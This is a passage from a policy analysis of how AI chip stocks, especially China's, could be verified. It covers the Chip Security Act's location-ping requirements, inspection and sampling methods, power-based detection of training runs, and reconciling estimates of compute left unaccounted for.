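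The inspections the bill describes may also be weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which a company could prepare for by moving chips in or out beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason. The Commerce Department could still require surprise inspections, since "periodic" does not rule them out. Rehman also criticises the deadlines, which are longer than in the bill's 2025 version. If the bill became law in December 2026, the requirement might not take effect until December 2027, and Nvidia would ship millions more chips in the meantime.

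By July 2026 lawmakers were trying to attach the bill and two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Support grew in November. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus for limits on chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures. His was the last approval the negotiators needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

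As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and the defence bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law in some form. Faisal describes the agreed version as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final text offers that choice, a company could comply with a method that failed CSET's security test.

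### What Nvidia says it can do

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

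Nvidia's products support Foster's account, which would be weak evidence alone because he wants the bill to pass. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that researchers have built a rudimentary ping-based system for the H100 and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own.

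The claim that location verification is infeasible is therefore hard to defend. It is fairer to call the method untested, because a prototype that locates an honest owner's chips does not show that the method would work against an owner who has months to attack them in a workshop. The public evidence does not include a large trial against such an owner.

Fleet Intelligence was originally optional, and smugglers would not opt in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (specialist AI cloud companies) outside the United States. The software can track chips for American government audits, but it would not show how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, because a chip can stay in Malaysia while a company in Beijing uses it.

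### Back doors and other objections

China objected to chip tracking before any law required it. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It published no evidence of a back door. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and a few days later it published a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware."

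Supporters of the Chip Security Act make a similar distinction between locating a chip and controlling it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says the Act would not create a kill switch. Companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The fund contrasts this with the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that had a built-in way for the government to read messages. A ping needs only the chip's identity and a time, and reveals nothing about the model the chip is running.

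Some advocates, however, want to go further. IAPS suggests that regulators might eventually lock or slow down chips in restricted places remotely. Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and a system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Chinese buyers who fear a remote shutdown may therefore be right about what some American lawmakers want, even if they are wrong about the H20. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that Beijing had also denounced the plan to put the chip measures in the defence bill.

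American critics worry more about security. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that tracking would give hackers a new target, and that putting the bill in the defence package has limited debate about it. Tech Policy Press warns that location signals could reveal sensitive sites and that the work would fall mainly on companies that already obey the law. The registry seems to pose a greater risk to sensitive sites than the pings do, since a stolen copy would show where every registered chip was supposed to be. The operator could reduce the damage by recording only the country for most chips, but inspectors would then need another way to find the building.

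### How much of China's compute pings could locate

Location verification would cover little of the compute already in China. Chinese-made chips account for about half of the 1.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's count by territory, and the United States has no practical way to make Huawei add tracking to the chips it sells in China. The rest are foreign chips imported or smuggled before any tracking requirement existed. Nvidia could offer new firmware for many of them, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

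The method would work better for chips sold from now on. If the keys stayed secure and most owners outside China replied, analysts could set a much tighter upper bound on how many new chips had been smuggled. They could also check some older chips, because the committee's text covers transfers within a foreign country as well as new exports. An owner in Malaysia who legally sold three-year-old H100s to another Malaysian company might have to add them to the system.

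Pings could also confirm that chips exported legally to China were still there, but not that they were still in a particular data centre. Seoul is about 950 km from Beijing, so even the fastest possible reply from Beijing to a server in Seoul could have come from anywhere in a large part of northeastern China. Checking a specific site would require a nearby server, which the Chinese government would have to allow.

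Huawei could build the same function into its Ascend chips, but Huawei would then issue the keys and supply the list of chips. It could leave 100,000 Ascends off the list, and a foreign verifier wouldn't know to ping them.

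## Inspecting declared sites under an agreement

With China's consent, inspectors could check a list of Huawei's chips against the chips in each listed building, and ask to enter unlisted buildings. No agreement gives anyone that right today, so the procedures below are proposals, many of them adapted from nuclear inspections. Counting chips on site takes little new technology, but establishing what they compute takes much more and involves closely guarded corporate and military secrets.

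### What a state would declare

Baker and colleagues distinguish two kinds of declaration. Owners would report which large clusters they have, and users would report what they ran on them, including model weights, training code and data. An agreement that only caps the number of chips needs the owners' reports and a check that they omit no large cluster. A cap should be easier to accept than a rule about training because a list of chips contains no models or customer data.

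A useful ownership report would give each site's address, owner and electrical capacity, and the model and serial number of every AI chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators might register any data centre drawing more than 1 megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a far stricter limit in a draft treaty led by the United States and China, which would ban any concentration of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

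The right threshold depends on the rule it supports. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations. At 40 percent of their 8-bit peak, 16 H100s would need about two and a half years to reach that limit, but 1,000 would need only two weeks. If the limit were 10^26 operations, 1,000 H100s would need four years, and a threshold of 1,000 would be reasonable. A threshold of 16 would also cover university departments and small firms, probably far more places than inspectors could visit.

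Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up registries of chips and data centres in less than a year. Their time estimates assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of the estimates.

### Counting and sampling

Inspectors would use their first visit to establish a baseline. A site with 100,000 chips in eight-chip servers has 12,500 servers. At 20 seconds per label, four inspectors could scan every server's label in about 17 hours. The labels don't show that each server holds eight chips, but opening every server would interrupt customers' work, so inspectors would open only a sample.

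They would pick serial numbers at random from the declaration after arriving and ask to see those chips. The chance of catching at least one missing chip is about

1 − (1 − m)^n

where m is the share of declared chips that are missing and n is the number checked. If 1 percent are missing and inspectors check 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95 percent.

| Share missing | 100 checked | 300 checked | 1,500 checked | 3,000 checked |
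|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.2% | 18% | 45% | 95% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 78% | 95% |

A random check of 300 chips is about as likely to reveal that 1 percent are missing at a site with a million chips as at one with 10,000, although the loss would be 10,000 chips instead of 100. Suppose China declared 2 million chips and a verifier wanted to detect whether 4,000 of them, or 0.2 percent, were missing. That many H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a year. Checking 1,500 chips chosen at random from the whole national register would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss. A handful of teams could do that every few months.

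The formula assumes that each check is independent. This fails if inspectors save time by checking all eight chips in each server they open, because an owner who moves chips usually moves whole servers. If 1 percent of the servers were missing, checking 300 chips in 38 servers would have only a 32 percent chance of revealing that any were gone. Inspectors should instead check one chip in each of 300 servers.

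Sampling from the register finds declared chips that are missing, but a government under a ceiling is mainly tempted to declare too few. Inspectors can test for that by choosing a rack position at random, reading the chip's number and looking for it in the register. The same formula applies, with m as the share of chips in the building that the owner did not declare.

Scher and Thiergart don't think a basic serial number is enough to identify a chip when the adversary is a state, and prefer a secret key or a physical peculiarity of the chip. An inspector could give the chip a random number to sign, as in the location pings but without timing the reply.

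Another proposed check is to compare the site's power draw with what the declared chips should need. By the proposal's figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. If a site that declared that many peaked at 150 megawatts, the extra 20 could power about 15,000 more, and inspectors should ask what else was running. The comparison is harder at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI servers and ordinary ones.

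One missing chip proves little, since it may be away for repair. If 5 percent of chips fail each year, a site with 100,000 loses about 14 a day. But if three chips in a sample of 300 were missing, the whole site would probably be missing between about 200 and 2,900, which would justify a full recount. Baker and colleagues recommend that verifiers respond to ambiguous findings in stages, first requesting clarification and then conducting a focused investigation. In extreme cases, verifiers could demand that the operator switch off some clusters while they investigate.

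### What a witnessed benchmark proves

Inspectors could also watch a machine run a benchmark such as Linpack. At the start, they would supply a random number from which the machine generates the equations it must solve, so that nobody could have prepared the answer. They would time the run with their own clock and check the answer by substituting it back into the equations.

Solving n equations takes about (2/3)n³ operations, while testing the answer by substitution takes about 2n², which is n/3 times fewer. For LineShine's record run, where n was 37.6 million, the test would take about 12.5 million times fewer operations, so the inspectors could do it on their own computer.

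A successful benchmark run proves that the machine reached at least the measured speed on that day. The machine may be faster, because its operators may have tuned the program badly or left some chips switched off. The run also doesn't show what the machine did last month, or how fast it is at other precisions. Inspectors at an AI site should therefore ask for a test at 16 or 8 bits.

A benchmark suits an owner who wants credit for a fast machine, but it can't confirm that a country is below a compute limit, because a low score is consistent with a large stock of chips. Multiplying the number of chips at a site by their peak speed gives an upper bound on what the site could do. The benchmark gives a lower bound, so the site's real capacity lies between the two.

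A witnessed test may be most useful on a single server. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's domestic production assumes that Huawei's Ascend 910C is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. If the chip were no faster at 8 bits, the estimate would fall by about 250,000 H100e. A witnessed 8-bit run well above the chip's 16-bit peak would rule out that possibility in an afternoon. A slow run would be less conclusive, since poor software could also explain it.

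### Monitoring between visits

After the baseline, inspectors mainly need to know which chips enter and leave. Scher and Thiergart propose that the two sides jointly monitor equipment entrances, which has a precedent in the START nuclear treaty. They estimate that governments could set this up in under two years. Inspectors would also install cameras facing the racks. Data centres already have security cameras, as Baker and colleagues point out, but letting a foreign agency rely on them would be new.

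Repairs need a separate procedure because technicians replace chips every day. The operator could keep each failed chip in a sealed room until an inspector had recorded its number and seen it destroyed. New chips would be added to the register at the factory. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants in the world that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, so inspectors could track new production more easily than they could trace the millions of chips already in use.

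Inspectors might be able to do some checks remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes live video walkthroughs in which the auditor directs the person holding the camera, and rates them as relatively established but relatively invasive. CSET judged video inspection too insecure to verify chips by itself. Inspectors could still use it between visits to check small details, such as whether a replacement server is in the rack the operator named.

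### Visits to undeclared places

Inspectors may also receive a lead about an undeclared building, perhaps from a satellite image or a former employee. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes challenge inspections for such cases, alongside supply chain tracking, mandatory reporting and power monitoring. A short-notice visit can establish whether the building contains AI servers on the day of the visit. This is easy at a large site, since 10 megawatts of servers and cooling would be obvious to anyone inside.

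Random visits are much less useful for finding undeclared sites than for checking declared ones. Suppose satellite analysis flags 500 buildings in a country and five of them hold undeclared chips. Inspectors who visited 50 at random would have a 41 percent chance of finding at least one of the five, and would need to visit about 225 to raise that chance to 95 percent. Baker and colleagues therefore treat inspections of undeclared places as a supplement, and put more weight on tracing chips from the factory and encouraging employees to come forward.

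Baker and colleagues also borrow from nuclear practice the idea of visiting buildings during construction. Inspectors would compare the walls, cabling and pipes with the owner's plans to confirm that a declared site has no extra hall, which is much easier before the servers arrive.

### Showing what the chips are used for

A cap on chips requires only counting and searching. A limit on training runs also requires evidence of what the chips did, and the basic method is to account for their time. A site with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 35 million of them, or 16 percent. If inspectors can confirm that more than 84 percent of the time went to permitted work or that the chips sat idle, too little remains for such a run. The limit on unaccounted time has to cover the whole country, because several sites could share one run.

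A verifier could confirm declared work by rerunning part of it. The operator saves the model's state at regular points during training, the verifier picks a short stretch at random, and a trusted computer repeats it to see whether the result matches. Exact repetition is difficult because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Baker and colleagues list six such obstacles to repeating a finished model's output and think engineers can remove all of them.

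Their 2025 report groups the possible evidence into six layers, each of which could verify compliance on its own if fully built. The report describes the layers' readiness in words and gives no development times, so the last column of the table below uses Scher and Thiergart's estimates for the most similar mechanisms.

| Layer | Evidence it would provide | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues | Development time, according to Scher and Thiergart |
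|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the work each chip did | Early versions exist, but severe security problems remain | 1–4 years |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Possible to retrofit, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | 2–5 years |
| Analogue sensors | Power and similar readings to compare with declared work | Possible to retrofit, with unsolved technical problems | 1–3 years for sensors, 1–6 for a trusted data centre |
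| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | Ready to implement, with uncertain effectiveness | Under 1 year |
| Interviews | Staff accounts that inspectors can compare | Simple and well precedented, with uncertain effectiveness | Under 1 year |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Already in use, with uncertain effectiveness | Under 1 year |

The three layers that rely on people are ready soonest because they need no new or complex technology. They also benefit from the large number of people who work on major AI projects, any of whom might report a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, and such papers leave out electricians and purchasing staff. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage may shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

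Chip-based records would be the most precise, but also the slowest to introduce. If existing chips proved too insecure, owners would have to replace them, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. Ansari classes counters that would record a chip's total operations as still requiring research, and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips.

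Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar view in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative. They rate types of agreement, and judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

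Scher and Thiergart sound more optimistic because they start with an easier task, locating the chips, which inspectors could begin with existing methods. They also stress that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, an inspector who is allowed to read the code on site has less need for a special chip. The reports' broad agreement is weaker support than it looks because Scher and Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, also contributed to the Oxford report.

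These timetables run from the start of a serious programme, and there is little evidence that one has begun. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that some mechanisms were one or two years away. In April 2026, Ansari still found no working prototype of a chip-based counter in the literature.

### Recognising training from a power meter

Recent work on analogue sensors has made some progress. In large-scale training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. Chips running a finished model to answer users' requests have no such shared rhythm, because requests arrive at different times and the system keeps regrouping them.

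The rhythm drifts, however, as chips warm up or one slow component delays the rest. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) adapted a sonar method to track the changing rhythm. Their program divides a recording into short pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and finds the most plausible path through the frequencies from one piece to the next. A steady path through the noise indicates training.

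In five-minute recordings, the program detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator was not trying to hide them. It raised false alarms in 1 percent of recordings that contained no main training run. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Ordinary billing meters, which typically record every 15 or 30 minutes, are too slow. The meter also has to sit on the input cable of the building or of a rack, so this method requires the host's consent, while satellite imaging does not.

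At a 1 percent false alarm rate, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day has 288 five-minute periods. A site that trained all day would set off at least 276. Inspectors should therefore ignore isolated alarms and act on a sustained run of them.

These results all come from simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training power from earlier work on electricity grids and built the model of ordinary use themselves. In their simulated data centre, one main job takes 90 percent of the peak power and eight small ones share the rest. Training might be harder to detect at a real site that divides its power more evenly. Other machinery with a cycle of about a second could also cause false alarms.

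Still, Ansari noted in April that no published study gave a false alarm rate for recognising training by its power use, so even a simulated figure is an advance. The next step is to record the power use of a working data centre whose operator reports what it was running. A positive reading would show only that synchronised training was probably under way, so inspectors would still need the operator's records to learn how large the run was.

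### Protecting what inspectors might see

The evidence about workloads includes model weights, which are among the industry's most valuable secrets because anyone who copied them could run the model. The usual proposal is to examine this evidence in a small data centre that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues describe one version as a room within a room. The inspecting side supplies and operates the computers in the inner room, so it can trust the results. The host controls the outer room, including every cable and everyone who leaves, so it can limit what information gets out.

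The host's data can then enter in bulk while only a short answer leaves, perhaps a pass or fail. The limit on size provides much of the protection. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters fill 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so carrying them out one kilobyte at a time would take 140 million answers. A short answer could still reveal a useful fact about the model, so both sides would have to agree on the tests beforehand.

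*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes that network taps record what a data centre runs and that the operator keep the recordings. At first, inspectors would receive only a signed hash of each recording, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. They would later pick some recordings at random, and the operator would load those into a secure computer that releases only an agreed summary. Comparing the hashes would show whether the operator had supplied the original recordings.

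Repeating a model's work also raises a privacy problem, because it requires keeping the prompts that customers typed. Baker and colleagues suggest storing the prompts for only a few days, letting large customers keep their own logs, and exempting small customers. Storage would add little expense, at roughly 0.01 percent of the cost of processing the same data with a large model.

Some AI chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run a program on combined data that neither can read. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to test a model privately. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions are secure enough for rival states to rely on.

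Military sites are the hardest case. Harack and colleagues think detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons are barely verifiable today and would be only somewhat easier to verify after five years of work. An agreement could have inspectors count the chips at a military site without checking what the chips are used for, and that count would be enough to verify a national cap. If the agreement exempted military sites entirely, every exempt chip would add to the uncertainty. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs only 16,000 chips as fast as H100s, so if 20,000 such chips were exempt, inspections elsewhere could not rule out a run of that size. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, which is a precedent for at least disclosing the locations of military sites.

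### What each side would have to reveal

China would have to disclose the information that outsiders find hardest to estimate, such as how many Ascends Huawei has delivered and which chips are at Horinger and Ulanqab. It would also have to list smuggled Nvidia chips, whose serial numbers could lead American investigators to the original buyers. Chinese laboratories that withheld TOP500 results also feared sanctions, so China would probably want a promise that nobody would use the declarations to enforce export controls, but Congress might well refuse to give one.

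The United States would have more to declare than China, because customs records suggest that it has roughly seven times as much AI compute. Foreign inspectors would need access to data centres owned by companies such as Microsoft, Google and SpaceXAI. These companies would have to reveal how many chips they own and, if the agreement included a rule on training, what they run on them. The US government would also have to decide what to declare at its military sites and nuclear weapons laboratories. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft agreement would risk leaking sensitive information and would give up the American lead in AI.

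Other countries would have to take part too. Neither the United States nor China could give inspectors access to the chips that ByteDance rents in Johor, for example, without Malaysia's agreement.

No agreement in force requires any country to declare its AI chips or where it keeps them, and diplomacy has not reached that level of detail. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, said AI should remain under human control, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). On 23 November, UN secretary-general António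 Guterres called for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

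## Reconciling the counts: how much compute remains unaccounted for

Until a state declares its chips, outsiders have an estimate of how many have entered the country and a much shorter list of buildings known to hold AI servers. Subtracting the chips in those buildings from the estimate gives the compute that nobody has located. Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation with uranium and plutonium, and their experience shows that a gap can mean very little.

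### Material unaccounted for

The IAEA calls the gap "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the amount a plant held at the start of a period, X is what arrived, Y is what left, and PE is the amount measured at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory. A plant that started with 500 kg, received 300 and shipped 350 should have 450 kg. If the measured amount is only 447 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

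Whether 3 kg matters depends on how the material was measured. If the material consists of countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result needs investigation. Powders and liquids nearly always leave a gap because every weighing and sample has some error. The IAEA expects an error of about 0.2 percent of the material at a uranium enrichment plant, 1 percent at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 25 percent in a store of nuclear waste.

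At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a standard error of 1 percent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. For inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of noticing a theft, with a 5 percent false alarm rate, the missing amount has to be about 3.3 times the standard error, or 260 kg. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the agency could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants, as the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* recounts.

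Chips can be counted individually, so inspectors with a full register should expect no gap between the register and their count. Outsiders have no register and must infer the stock from revenue, memory supplies and newspaper reports. For now, they can only estimate China's chips, much as inspectors estimate the material in nuclear waste.

### The balance for China

For a country, the calculation is

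unaccounted-for compute = estimated national stock − compute at identified sites

ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million H100e in China. Replacing its smuggling estimate with Epoch AI's higher median raises the total to about 2 million.

| | Median, H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
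| Stock | 2.02 million | 1.5–3.0 million |
| Identified sites | 174,000 | |
| Unaccounted for | 1.85 million | 1.3–2.8 million |

The range for the stock assumes that the errors in its three parts are independent. If all three parts were at the bottom or top of their ranges together, the stock's range would be 1.2 to 3.3 million.

The site figures also have to match the date of the stock figures, which run to about the end of 2025. Epoch AI put Huawei's Horinger site at 19,000 H100e at that point, and using its August 2026 figure of 81,000 would subtract chips that the stock doesn't include. The other two sites, Ulanqab and Zhangbei, may also have grown in 2026, so 174,000 is probably a little high.

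Outsiders have therefore located less than a tenth of China's compute, mostly because they have studied only three sites, while the industry ministry counts 52 large facilities. Broken chips also add to the gap, because ChinaTalk didn't subtract them from the stock. If 5 percent fail each year and the average chip is 18 months old, about 150,000 H100e no longer works, nearly as much as all three sites hold.

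The gap will be larger by the end of 2026. Adding Huawei's expected output for the year and the 40,000 H200s that have reached the mainland brings the stock to 2.9 million H100e, while the three sites should have about 260,000. That leaves about 2.7 million unaccounted for, not counting any chips smuggled in 2026, the year's output from smaller Chinese designers or the H200s stored in Hong Kong.

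### How large a hidden site would have to be

The 90 percent range for smuggled compute alone spans 1.3 million H100e, equal to the compute of sixteen sites the size of Horinger. The range for the whole stock spans about 1.5 million H100e.

A 90 percent range is about 3.3 standard errors wide, the same multiple that inspectors need at the plutonium plant, so its width is roughly the smallest secret stock that subtraction would reliably reveal. Even if analysts had found every openly held chip in China, that threshold would be roughly 1.5 million H100e. A secret site with 100,000 would be indistinguishable from error. If analysts somehow learned the exact amount of smuggling, the threshold would fall to about 600,000, still equal to seven sites the size of Horinger.

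Some errors partly cancel because they affect both sides of the subtraction. If Huawei's 910C is no faster at 8 bits than at 16, the stock estimate falls by about 250,000 H100e, but the estimate for Ulanqab also falls by about 60,000.

Further inspections can shrink the gap in a chip count. Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, at first failed to find about 50,000 chips. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of them, Grunewald reports, though it hasn't said how many were there. Nvidia told American officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

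Removing the 50,000 chips would lower the estimate from Epoch AI's diversion model by nearly 180,000 H100e, because the model scales up each case to allow for undetected ones. That is about as much compute as analysts have located in all of China. New evidence could also raise the estimate. Grunewald cites a report, based on two people who know a Megaspeed executive, that the executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That is about half of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips, and it is unclear how much the shipments overlap with cases already on its list.

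### A higher estimate from a global balance

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis have in effect calculated a MUF for the whole world. They compare the Nvidia chips leaving factories with those installed in data centres outside China, and conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips ended up in China. That would be about 1.2 million H100e at 1.3 kilowatts per H100, or 1.8 million at the efficiency of Colossus 2's newer chips.

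Both figures are far above Epoch AI's median of 660,000, but SemiAnalysis published in December 2026 and Epoch AI's total stops a year earlier. Nanos and colleagues estimate that public trade statistics for 2026 include at least $11 billion of suspicious server shipments. At the price per H100e in Epoch AI's Supermicro figures, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100e. Adding these to Epoch AI's median gives about 1.3 million, so SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI could both be roughly right if smuggling sped up sharply in 2026.

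The global balance has the same weakness as the national one. Chips that left a factory but never appeared in a known data centre may be in a warehouse or in a building that SemiAnalysis missed. Much of SemiAnalysis's data is available only to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check how thorough its search was.

### Working back from what the chips do

Nick Corvino's demand-side estimate for ChinaTalk avoids counting chips altogether and starts from the work they do.

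Corvino's largest category for running finished models is business use. OpenAI disclosed that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens (pieces of text) a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Together they use at least 290 trillion tokens a year, which requires 41,000 H100e at 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour. Corvino added a guess for other American companies, assumed that Chinese businesses use 40 percent as much, and arrived at 50,000 H100e. Casual use adds little, since 300 million people asking a few short questions a day need only about 1,000 H100e. Recommendation systems, video generation, surveillance and other uses brought the total to 237,000 H100e running continuously.

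He then allowed for idle chips:

1. If chips that serve users are busy 55 percent of the time, 237,000 running means about 431,000 installed.
2. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip is available for about 2,336 hours a year, so training needs another 128,000.
3. The total is about 558,000. Corvino assumes that only 20 percent of the chips China has ever bought are working at a given moment, and dividing by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

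The result matches ChinaTalk's supply count when that count includes rented chips. But the last step multiplies everything by five, based on a 20 percent figure that Corvino took from conversations and the range other people commonly propose. At 10 percent the total would be 5.6 million H100e, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million. With both allowances applied, each H100e serving users adds nine to the estimated national stock. Corvino is least confident about the 45,000 H100e he assigned to surveillance, the military and industry. If the true figure were twice that, the total would rise by about 400,000.

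The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20 percent as the share of all chips working at a given moment, but he divides 558,000 by it, and that figure already includes chips that are switched on but waiting for work. Dividing only the working chips, about 271,000 including 34,000 for training averaged over the year, gives a total of about 1.4 million. The 2.8 million total holds only if four-fifths of China's chips are not deployed at all.

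The estimates also differ in coverage. Corvino describes his result as the number of chips China has purchased, so it should be compared with the 1.8 million chips inside the country, not the 2.8 million total that includes rented chips. The close match between the two medians therefore looks largely like luck, and Corvino raises the possibility that both are wrong in ways that cancel out.

### The official total

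China's official figure for the end of 2025, 1,590 exaflop/s at 16 bits, is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. This is near the low end of the estimated range for China's total stock and at the top of the range for legal imports and domestic chips alone. The second range would be the right comparison if owners don't report smuggled chips to the government.

The growth of the official total can also be checked against estimated supply. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) labels the June 2025 figure as 16-bit, like the ministry's figure for June 2026, so the two are comparable. The increase between them is equivalent to 1.4 million H100s. Half of Huawei's estimated output for 2025 plus half of its expected output for 2026 is about 700,000 H100e. Smuggling at the 2025 rate would add 480,000, and smaller Chinese designers could supply much of the rest. The official growth is therefore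 plausible if the ministry's total includes smuggled chips. But if the ministry used the higher of Nvidia's two advertised speeds, the real increase was only 700,000 H100e, which Huawei could have supplied alone. The supply estimates are consistent with both readings, which imply very different amounts of smuggling.

### Which estimates are really separate

Several estimates cluster around 2 million H100e, but many of them draw on the same data.

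| Estimate for about the end of 2025 | H100e in China | Inputs shared with other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's supply count | 1.8 million | Epoch AI's chip data, the CNAS smuggling model |
| The same with Epoch AI's smuggling median | 2.0 million | Epoch AI's chip data, press reports of smuggling |
| Epoch AI's customs-based share | about 2.0 million | Epoch AI's estimates of domestic production |
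| Official total, converted | 1.6 million | None known |
| Corvino's demand estimate | 2.8 million, or 1.4 million without the double count | None known |

The customs figure is 10 percent of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimated worldwide. Epoch AI published the 10 percent share in October 2026, so the calculation assumes the share was about the same ten months earlier.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese owners hold just over 5 percent of the world's compute, or about 1.12 million H100e, counting only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips. ChinaTalk's legal and domestic totals add up to 1.16 million H100e without the smaller Chinese designers. The two figures are close because ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data for those three companies, so an error in Epoch AI's Huawei data would make both wrong.

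The smuggling estimates also share a source, and CNAS (2025) calls some of its own marketplace data "patchy and likely unreliable". Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* appears to support the estimates, but it may well have started from them. It projects that the American lead in compute would grow from 6 times to 12 times in 2027 if Washington cut off smuggling, uncontrolled renting and H200 sales. The lead would double only if those channels supplied about half of the compute Chinese companies can use. ChinaTalk's figures put smuggled and rented chips at 52 percent, and Grunewald puts them at almost half.

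The official total and the demand estimate are the most independent checks, but they are also among the hardest to interpret. They therefore support a stock of 1 to 3 million H100e better than a single figure of 2 million.

### A million untraced chips

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data to set a limit on the largest hidden cluster anywhere. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide, they count 15.7 million as traced to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million belong to China as a whole, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million unexplained. (They call the units chips, but Epoch AI's totals are in H100e. It credits Google with about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total.)

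Chips count as "traced" here if estimates assign them to an owner, even if no one has seen them. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) divides estimated sales among owners using company disclosures and analysts' figures. It puts Google's own chips at 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e. That 1.4 million range for one well-known company is larger than the entire unexplained remainder, so a million is a rough guide to how much could be hidden, not a strict limit.

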